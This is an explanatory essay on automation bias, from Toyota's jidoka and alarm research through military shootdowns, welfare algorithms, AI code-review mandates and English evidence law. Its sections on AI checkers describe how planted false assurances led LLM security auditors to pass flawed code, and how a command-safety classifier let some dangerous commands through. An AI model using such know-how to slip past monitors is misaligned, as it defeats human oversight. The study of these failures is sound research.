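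Toyota's word for autonomation, *jidoka*, is pronounced like the usual Japanese word for automation but written with a character that includes the sign for a person. Toyota translates it loosely as "automation with a human touch". According to Gemba Academy's *Taiichi Ohno*, Ohno distinguished a machine that is merely "running", and may be producing defects, from one that is "working". The industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo called autonomation "pre-automation". He counted 23 stages between manual work and full automation. A fully automated machine would correct its own faults as well as detect them, but Shingo thought that adding correction cost too much and that autonomation already gave 90% of the benefit.

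Autonomation has four steps: detect the abnormality, stop, fix the immediate fault, and find its cause so that it does not happen again. A machine can detect the abnormality and stop, but people have to repair the fault and investigate its cause, and they need to know which machine has stopped. In *TPS and Jidoka*, Tomo Harada, who worked at Toyota for 35 years, told Smalley that the company first put a light on each machine and later hung large boards of lights above the machines. These signals are called *andon*, after a Japanese paper lantern.

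Any worker on an assembly line can trigger the andon too, by pulling a cord when they see a defect or fall behind. In one common arrangement, the first pull calls the team leader while the line keeps moving, and the line stops only if they cannot solve the problem in time.

### What silence proves

A worker who looks after several machines monitors them mainly through their signals. If no light comes on, she assumes they are all working. Toyota presents autonomation as a way to save labour and prevent defects. Research on alarms supports the inference that it can also make people overtrust a machine that reports no fault.

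Suppose a machine produces faulty items at a rate *p*, and a monitor catches a share *d* of the faults and never gives a false alarm. Then

chance of a fault after silence = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If 2% of items are faulty and the monitor catches 80% of the faults, 1,000 items include 20 faulty ones. The monitor flags 16 of them and leaves 984 items unflagged, four of which are faulty, so an unflagged item has about a 0.4% chance of being faulty. If a new kind of fault replaces the old one and is equally common, but the monitor catches only 20% of it, 16 of the 996 unflagged items are faulty, or about 1.6%.

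When the machine does not stop, the worker cannot tell whether its faults are of the old kind or the new kind. With the new kind, the machine may even seem to have improved, because it stops four times in 1,000 items instead of 16. On the earlier figures for a human check (£2 per check, 80% detection, £500 per missed error), checking an item that did not stop the machine saves an average of about £1.60 with the old faults and £6.40 with the new ones. Because the check costs £2, she is right to skip it with the old faults but wrong to skip it with the new ones.

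Monitors tend to be worse at catching new kinds of fault because people design them around old ones. Toyota tells its engineers to do a job by hand first, learn what goes wrong, and then build the detection into the machine. Harada says some of Toyota's error-proofing devices came from analysing past mistakes. He also lists conditions that are hard to monitor, such as the sharpness of a cutting tool or the concentration of the liquid that cools hot metal. People have to maintain these, or the machine may make defective parts.

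A run of items without an alarm is also weaker evidence than the run of correct entries that first reassured the clerk. She had compared each entry with the invoice, whereas the monitor may have missed a fault in an item it didn't flag. A very long run without an alarm can even suggest that the monitor is missing faults. If 2% of items are faulty and the monitor catches 80% of the faults, the chance of 200 items in a row without an alarm is only 4%. If it catches 20%, the chance is about 45%. Someone who knows the usual fault rate should therefore test the monitor after a long run without alarms, unless she has reason to think the machine has improved.

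### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in his narrower use of the word, is taking no precautions while it is silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance after an experiment in which students did a task similar to controlling a production process, with a warning light to help them. The students partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were, but kept responding to useless ones throughout. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) made compliance and reliance the basis for analysing warning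 systems in general.

False alarms and misses should affect these two responses differently. The table includes the two monitors from the earlier example and adds a third that gives false alarms.

| Monitor (2% of items faulty) | Alarms per 1,000 items | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, no false alarms | 16 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Catches 20%, no false alarms | 4 | 100% | 1.6% |
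| Catches 80%, false alarm on 10% of good items | 114 | 14% | 0.45% |

With the last monitor, a sensible worker would be slower to act on an alarm, since six out of seven are false, but she would trust the machine almost as much as before when no alarm sounds. With the monitor that catches only 20% of faults, she would act on every alarm and pay more attention to the machine between alarms.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly this pattern in two experiments, with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with the help of an alarm. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures. Misses by the alarm were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants took time from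 those tasks to check the gauges. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

A related experiment tracked people's eyes to see what they did while the alarm was silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two had alarms that were 60% reliable, one giving mostly false alarms and the other mostly misses. The researchers told each group with an alarm that it was perfect or which kind of error to expect.

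| Alarm | Time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods | Failures detected in busy periods | Delay before looking at the gauges in busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 92% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 58% | 4 seconds |

The pilots with a perfect alarm spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as those with no alarm. This is good evidence that people rely on an alarm's silence instead of checking for themselves, but it doesn't show overtrust, because the researchers had correctly told these pilots that the alarm was perfect. The same habit becomes dangerous when people wrongly believe that an alarm catches everything.

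Both unreliable alarms were worse than no alarm when the pilots were busy. Pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm, yet detected far fewer failures in busy periods. When the alarm sounded, they looked as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots who expected false alarms were almost as slow to look as pilots with no alarm. They also kept watching the gauges during silence, although their alarm missed only one failure in ten. False alarms therefore seem to have reduced their reliance on silence as well as their compliance.

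Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this more thoroughly with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and had to notice when a gauge left its safe range. Half of the 80 half-minute trials contained a failure. One group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

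The misses did not harm compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to real alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with a perfect one (0.41). Students with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They also tracked the target worse during silence than students with the perfect alarm, even though silence from their alarm always meant the gauge was safe. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance.

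Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happens because false alarms are more noticeable. A person who looks at the gauge after a false alarm can see the mistake immediately, and may decide that the whole system is unreliable. But she may never learn about a miss. In this experiment, the screen flashed after every trial to show students whether they had been right, so they learned about misses within seconds, whereas factory workers may not learn about one until a customer complains.

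Students who had the miss-prone alarm accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials in which it missed a failure. Skitka's students, also warned that their aid could miss events, failed to respond to 41% of those it missed. The tasks differed, but so did the miss rates. The alarm missed four failures in five, while Skitka's aid missed only six events in 100. People can evidently learn to distrust a monitor's silence if it misses events often enough, but users of a good monitor rarely get that practice.

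### AI systems that check AI outputs

Companies now use software to check AI outputs for errors, much as Toyota used switches to monitor its lathes. An invoice program may give each reading a confidence score, its own estimate of how likely the reading is to be right, and send only the low-scoring readings to the clerk. If the program reads a 1 as a 7 and gives that reading a high score, the clerk gets no warning and never sees the invoice. Companies also use one language model to grade another model's answers or review the code it writes.

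These checkers can be better than people. The classifier that replaced manual approval in Claude Code reportedly blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But it let about one in nine dangerous commands through without warning, and a user who has stopped reading commands would probably not notice them.

Some checkers also depend on the output of other tools. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) examines language models that look for security flaws in code with the help of a static-analysis tool, which analyzes code without running it. The tool can warn that a safety check is missing or report that it is present, and the study tests whether the models notice when the tool is wrong.

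They took real software in two versions, one with a flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. They gave the models true notes about the code, a false assurance about the flawed version, or a false alarm about the fixed one. One false assurance was that line 12 checked that a number was not negative, when the line contained no such check. A model could refute each false note by reading the code. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies, and 16,572 audits.

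With true notes, the model deepseek-chat found the flaw in 75% of the flawed versions. With false assurances about the same operations, it found 64%. False alarms had the opposite effect from the one they might have been expected to have, and the share of fixed versions that the model correctly cleared rose from 67% to 79%. The model went to look for the check that was supposedly missing, found it and rejected the alarm. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. (These figures come from a search for certain phrases, which misses some disputes.)

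Liu and Gao then tested seven models that they had not used before. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after false assurances − shift towards "vulnerable" after false alarms.

False assurances moved verdicts an average of 11 percentage points towards "safe". False alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Counting the second shift as negative, the asymmetry was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24), calculated from unrounded figures. In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 points.

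The models could often spot a false assurance when asked. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that the main problem was that the models didn't check, but that isn't the whole explanation, because deepseek-chat refuted all the false assurances about a piece of code less often than it refuted all the false alarms. It may also be harder to prove that a check is missing from the code than to find one that exists.

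Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on another, where the gain was not significant. A separate verification step, which checked each claim against the code and showed the auditing model any contradictions, worked better. On 300 new pairs, it raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant.

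On the first set of code, qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, while kimi-k2.6, which called almost everything vulnerable, was hardly affected by either. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so the study does not show how often real tools give wrong assurances. Still, true notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which was not significant. A company that adds a tool's assurances to an AI review may therefore lose more when an assurance is wrong than it gains when one is right.

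### Checkers with the same blind spots

Two checks are much better than one only if the second catches errors that the first misses:

chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did.

Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and a grader catches 16 of them. If a second grader catches 80% of the remaining four, an average of 0.8 errors get past both, and an answer that both approve has about a 0.08% chance of being wrong. But if the second grader comes from the same developer and learned from similar data, it may catch only 10% of the errors that the first missed. About 3.6 errors then remain, and the chance is 0.37%, hardly better than the 0.4% with one grader, even though a manager sees two approvals in both cases.

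The same problem arises between the model that produces an answer and the model that checks it. A programming model may overlook the possibility that a customer's age is blank and write code that crashes when it is. A reviewer based on the same model may overlook the same case and approve the code. The reviewer could catch 80% of other programmers' errors but only 20% of this model's. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the reviewer catches the kinds of errors that the producing model makes.

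A confidence score is especially vulnerable because the same system produces the answer and estimates how likely that answer is to be wrong. Liu and Gao review research that found language models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They do better when they can check their reasoning against something reliable. A reviewer can run the code or open the source that an answer cites, and a clerk can compare the total with the purchase order. Toyoda's loom had such an external check because it stopped in response to the thread itself.

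### The distrust built into autonomation

Toyota's version of autonomation also encourages distrust of machines, because it starts from the assumption that they will produce defects. Its 1973 handbook rejects the excuse that a defect is only one in a thousand and calls for investigating every failure. It says the first thing to teach new workers is how to stop the line. If a worker needs 70 seconds for a job and the line allows 60, the line should stop for ten seconds each time until supervisors improve the process. Workers with this authority can act on faults the machine did not detect.

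Under the handbook, workers also check machines that have not reported a fault. Fast presses drop their parts into a chute, and after 50 or 100 have collected, somebody inspects the first and the last. If both are good, the batch goes on to the next stage. This works well for a tool that breaks and stays broken, because the last part will be bad, but poorly for occasional faults. If one random part in a batch of 50 is defective, the chance that it is the first or last is 4%.

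Even so, the worker with 20 looms can pull a cord only for a problem that she sees, and the looms' automatic stops give her little reason to look. Toyota partly makes up for this by investigating the faults that get through. Harada helped develop an andon system that records minor stops and problems that had gone unnoticed, so that engineers can deal with them. A company that installs a model grader and moves its human reviewers to other work saves labour in the same way. But unless it also traces the errors that reach its customers and improves the grader to catch them, the grader will keep missing the same kinds of error.

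## Workplace rules that make following the machine the easy choice

A worker can follow an automated output she doubts because her employer's rules make that quicker or safer than overriding it. Suppose a benefits officer thinks a scoring program has wrongly marked a claim as fraudulent. To release the payment, she has to fill in a form, find a manager to sign it and fall behind on her other files. Her name is on the form if she turns out to be mistaken, whereas most people will blame the program if she accepts a wrong score. Even if her trust in the program matches its accuracy, she will behave much like someone who overtrusts it.

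### The price of an override

An override, a decision to depart from the automated output, costs the officer some effort, *c*. If the output was right after all, her mistake brings her blame, *b*₁. If she follows an output that is wrong, she gets blame *b*₂. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the output is wrong. Following it has an expected cost to her of *p* × *b*₂, and overriding it has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b*₁. If she thinks only of herself, she overrides when

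*p* > (*c* + *b*₁) ÷ (*b*₁ + *b*₂).

With *c* = 1, *b*₁ = 10 and *b*₂ = 2, the threshold is 11/12, or 92%, so she releases the payment only if she is almost certain that the score is wrong. If both kinds of mistake bring blame of 10, the threshold falls to 11/20, or 55%.

A simpler form would help her only partly, because even if an override took no effort, unequal blame (10 against 2) would keep the threshold at 83%. If the effort is greater than the blame for following a wrong output, the threshold rises above 100%, so she will follow an output even when she knows it is wrong.

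The blame for following the machine also depends on how often errors are discovered. If a wrongful refusal would bring blame of 20 but only one in ten is discovered, *b*₂ is 2.

The best threshold for everyone affected may be far lower. Suppose wrongly withholding a payment does 50 units of harm to a family, wrongly releasing one does 10 to the public, and the effort is still 1. Replacing blame with harm in the formula gives 11/60, or 18%. Whenever the officer puts the chance of an error between 18% and 92%, the office's rules push her towards the more harmful choice.

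Real officers often care about claimants, and few could put a number on *p*. The formula is therefore better at predicting which way a rule will push officers than how many overrides an office will see. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, drew on 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found some support for the formula's main assumptions. Making officials accountable for their decisions seemed to counteract some automation bias. Some officials used algorithms they had misgivings about, and others did not use an algorithm even though they trusted it.

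### How each rule acts on the worker

When a decision has a default, doing nothing counts as agreeing. If the officer's screen opens with "refuse" already filled in, only disagreement takes work. If it opened blank and she had to write up either decision, both would take equal effort, and with equal blame the threshold would fall from 55% to 50%. A default has a much larger effect when there is a deadline, because a worker who is still undecided when time runs out has accepted the output.

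Many employers require a written justification for overriding the machine but not for agreeing with it. Writing one takes effort, and the signed record makes it easier to blame the worker later. With both blames at 10, raising *c*, the added burden of overriding, from 1 to 4 lifts the threshold from 55% to 70%, so workers must be surer that the machine is wrong before they override it. The rule is still reasonable to defend because it restrains workers who would override out of prejudice or on a whim. If the system is usually more accurate than they are, fewer overrides may also mean fewer mistakes.

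Time quotas are a less visible deterrent to overrides. An officer who must finish 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, so an override that takes 36 minutes uses the time allotted to three files. A quota also keeps her from finding out which outputs are wrong. If the program errs in 5% of cases, an officer who has not opened a file can only assume a 5% chance of error, which is far below any of these thresholds. Even if the chance in a particular case is 95%, she would have to read the file to learn that.

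Some managers set a target for how often workers should agree with the system. The worker is then penalized for every override, even a correct one, which has the same effect as making overrides take more effort. With both blames at 10 and *c* = 1, a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 100%, so she never gains by overriding.

A worker who has only drilled a routine sequence can carry it out quickly but has no practice at telling a wrong output from a right one, so she seldom becomes confident enough to object. Thin staffing removes the colleague who could have given a second opinion and often leaves the job to a newcomer, who has less standing to contradict the system.

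The most direct rule is an order to use the tool. An employee who relies on her own judgement instead risks trouble for refusing the tool, even if all her decisions are right.

### Patriot and its automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and both guide interceptor missiles toward those targets. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the two services set very different rules for using similar automation.

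| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic operation | Picks out threats, and a person decides whether to fire | The same |
| Automatic operation | Fires unless a person stops it | The same |
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement by default | Several sailors identify each contact, even in automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the software | Warnings that the equipment may fail |
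| Worst known failure | Two allied aircraft in 2003, three dead | An airliner in 1988, 290 dead |

Patriot's default came about gradually. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes the history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was to avoid automatic mode.

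That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the results, though scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. The Army then cut crews' training and required less experience of them. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a member of the team investigating the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

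An earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had repeatedly shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Army investigators criticised that training as "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly for ballistic missiles were partly to blame for the friendly fire, because officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

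Almost everything in the air during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The Patriot air defence system engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly successfully, and none did any damage. It also shot down two coalition aircraft, so two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

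Even a very accurate classifier could have produced that result. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would have caused about two false alarms, alongside nine real ones. This estimate treats each flight as a single chance of error, though radars observed many flights repeatedly and others not at all. The crews faced the same problem as the doctor who moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme. They had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be real, and then went to a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

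### The two shootdowns

Patriot classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry listed several contributory factors, including the criteria for classifying such missiles, the rules of engagement, Patriot's firing doctrine, the crew's training, the battery's autonomous operation and the procedures for the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that this identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, so the crews also lacked a good independent check.

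After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to allow time to recheck targets before firing. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

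Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrong identification, which is a commission error. The tactical director, by contrast, misunderstood what his order would do. A default can therefore kill people even when somebody distrusts the machine and tries to slow it down.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In the formula's terms, the Army had made *b*₂ look close to zero for years and raised it only after people had died, so the crews had not expected the blame and it could not have affected their decisions.

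The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, Hawley had seen no substantial increase in training time, and crew members still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests when events did not follow the script. But he did not want to abolish the automatic mode. If many missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on approving each shot could be overwhelmed, and people would then die because the crew trusted the system too little.

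### AEGIS and the Vincennes

The Navy's rules put more weight on human judgement. Several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a contact, and Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual's warning that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not be working. The manual dates from 1991, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Navy trained crews before the disaster of 3 July 1988. Under the same manual, crews who are short of time and have received no valid friendly signal should assume that the contact is an enemy, so a crew that doubts its equipment can still be quick to fire.

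On that day, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. They had reasons to be afraid, since an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had suggested an attack was likely that weekend.

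The crew reported that the plane was descending. It was climbing inside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, which compares the Pentagon's first statements with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation. Fogarty found little fault with AEGIS, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the plane as civilian, but the findings on altitude and flight path support a weaker claim, that the crew had correct data in front of them and misread it.

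This doesn't necessarily mean that they distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite later Navy research that pointed to the design of the displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the plane was not joining the attack. The crew's starting assumption that the plane was hostile came from people, not from a machine, and anyone who thought otherwise had to prove it in minutes.

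According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised to modify the displays and announced that nobody would be disciplined. The memo that approved Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even called for an administrative censure to be withdrawn. The officer who failed to stop an automatic launch in 2003 therefore came closer to punishment than the crew that misread correct data in 1988. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and an officer who compared them would have little reason to think that following the machine was either riskier or safer for his career.

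The Vincennes case proves that doctrine favouring human judgement can also fail, but it doesn't establish which doctrine is safer. The difference in deaths comes mostly from the kind of aircraft each crew hit, and a fair comparison would require data on how often each service faced an ambiguous contact and judged it correctly.

### Police, job centres and nursing homes

Decisions in civilian offices are slower and better recorded, so researchers can often measure how frequently workers follow the system. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits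 algorithms, reported in its 2022 external audit of VioGén that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases.

In a 2024 New York Times investigation, Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré described a judicial review of the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system have one of these ratings, so some of the deaths would fall into this group even if the scores were good. But officers have a reason to leave a rating alone, because raising it commits colleagues to extra patrols straight away, and they face blame for not raising it only if the woman is attacked and somebody reviews the file.

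Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode the computer far less often. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a 24-question interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, classed as furthest from work, could get very little. Clerks could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reasons they gave were lack of time, fear of repercussions from their supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The first two are pressures from their employer, and only the third is a form of trust. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against part of its legal basis.

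Managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, set staff an explicit target for agreeing with the company's nH Predict tool, which estimates how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported from internal documents that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's prediction, and later within 1%. For a prediction of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across a case manager's patients, she could still give one patient ten extra days, but she would have to cut those days from other patients' stays.

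UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care and does not decide what the insurer pays for. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2024 that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures do not measure how much the tool contributed to the rise.

Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals and that over 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. By those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those reversals are weak evidence about the 9,980 refusals that nobody appealed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. He did not rule on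 whether the allegations were true, and the case moved to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents.

### What an agreement rate can prove

A 95% agreement rate sounds like rubber-stamping, but it is exactly what perfect reviewers would produce if the system were wrong 5% of the time. An agreement rate therefore means little without an error rate. Combining the two gives a lower limit on over-reliance, because at best every override corrects a wrong output:

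share of wrong outputs followed ≥ 1 − (override rate ÷ error rate).

If the result is negative, the lower limit is zero. Nobody knows the true error rates of VioGén or the Polish system, so the table uses several assumed rates. For VioGén, an error means a risk level that was too low, because officers could only raise the level.

| If the system is wrong in | VioGén (5% overrides): at least this share of errors stood | Poland (0.58% overrides): at least this share of errors stood |
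|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 0% | 42% |
| 5% of cases | 0% | 88% |
| 20% of cases | 75% | 97% |

The Polish figure is much stronger evidence than the Spanish one. If clerks corrected every wrong profile, then fewer than six in 1,000 were wrong, which is hard to believe when the profiles were based on a short interview about a person's whole working life. But a clerk who disliked a profile might have changed the person's answers instead, which would not have counted as an override.

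Workers who let most errors stand may not overtrust the system. Some may recognise the errors but fear the consequences of saying so. Others may have no usable evidence against the output, like the person who cannot read a medical scan. Deferring can also be the right policy. Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring people from interfering when a machine performs substantially better than they do, because their changes would make the results worse. But a complete bar would also rule out justified overrides, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg.

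An employer could separate these explanations by changing one rule at a time without changing the software. If staff correct more of the software's errors after managers drop the agreement target, they could already spot those errors under the old rule. Laws that mandate human review of automated decisions rarely require this kind of evidence.

### Orders to use AI

Since 2025, some employers have ordered staff to use AI tools, usually to increase output. Shopify told all its staff that it expected them to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers who would not adopt it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples and studies a third company in detail. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this unnamed, mid-sized software firm announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months.

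The target was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for approval, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

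The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of code reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that a person had commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more careful work than before, but the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Late in the study, the company began to approve some requests automatically after an AI review.

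The target rewarded merged code and gave reviewers no credit for catching mistakes, so a reviewer who questioned a change spent her own time and held back a colleague's numbers. This fits the override formula, but the study cannot show that the target caused the decline in review. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose as each developer began using AI and then used it more. The AI tools might have overwhelmed reviewers even without a target, and the study had no comparison company without one.

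Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, those the company had labelled AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The reviewers seem to have been short of time rather than unusually trusting of AI.

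The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would have had to undo unreviewed code if it had been breaking the product every day.

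A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because developers can revert only the faults they notice. Suppose that 4% of changes used to be faulty and developers noticed and reverted half of them. If 6% are now faulty and developers notice and revert only a third, the revert rate is 2% in both periods. The rate also misses faults that developers repair without a revert, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. If there are three times as many changes, even a constant rate means about three times as many reverts. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

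*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and human review was less common for AI-written code there too. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests contained traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024, but the rate for AI-written requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. Unlike He and colleagues' comparison, this one does not hold the developer constant, so part of the gap may come from who uses AI and on which projects. Comments per line of code also fell for both kinds of request. Reviewers may have started to read human-written code less closely too, or it may have needed fewer corrections.

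## The legal presumption that computers work properly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. This rebuttable presumption can affect anyone whom a computer record incriminates, whereas an employer's rules apply only to its own staff. If till records show £400 missing from a cashier's shifts, the prosecution does not have to prove that the tills add up correctly unless the cashier gives the court some reason to think that they may not.

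### From proof to presumption

Until 2000, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that it met the conditions in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out these conditions. The document was inadmissible as evidence of what it stated unless the party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

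In practice, a party could meet this test with very little evidence. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for the shop's tills. She knew how the tills were supposed to work and could say they had been working without trouble. The judges thought an expert would rarely be necessary.

In 1997 the Law Commission proposed repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main causes of error, since most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from data entered incorrectly. It also thought that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify, and that a party might need to use a document from its opponent's computer. Without section 69, courts would presume that a computer was working properly, as they already did with mechanical devices such as traffic lights.

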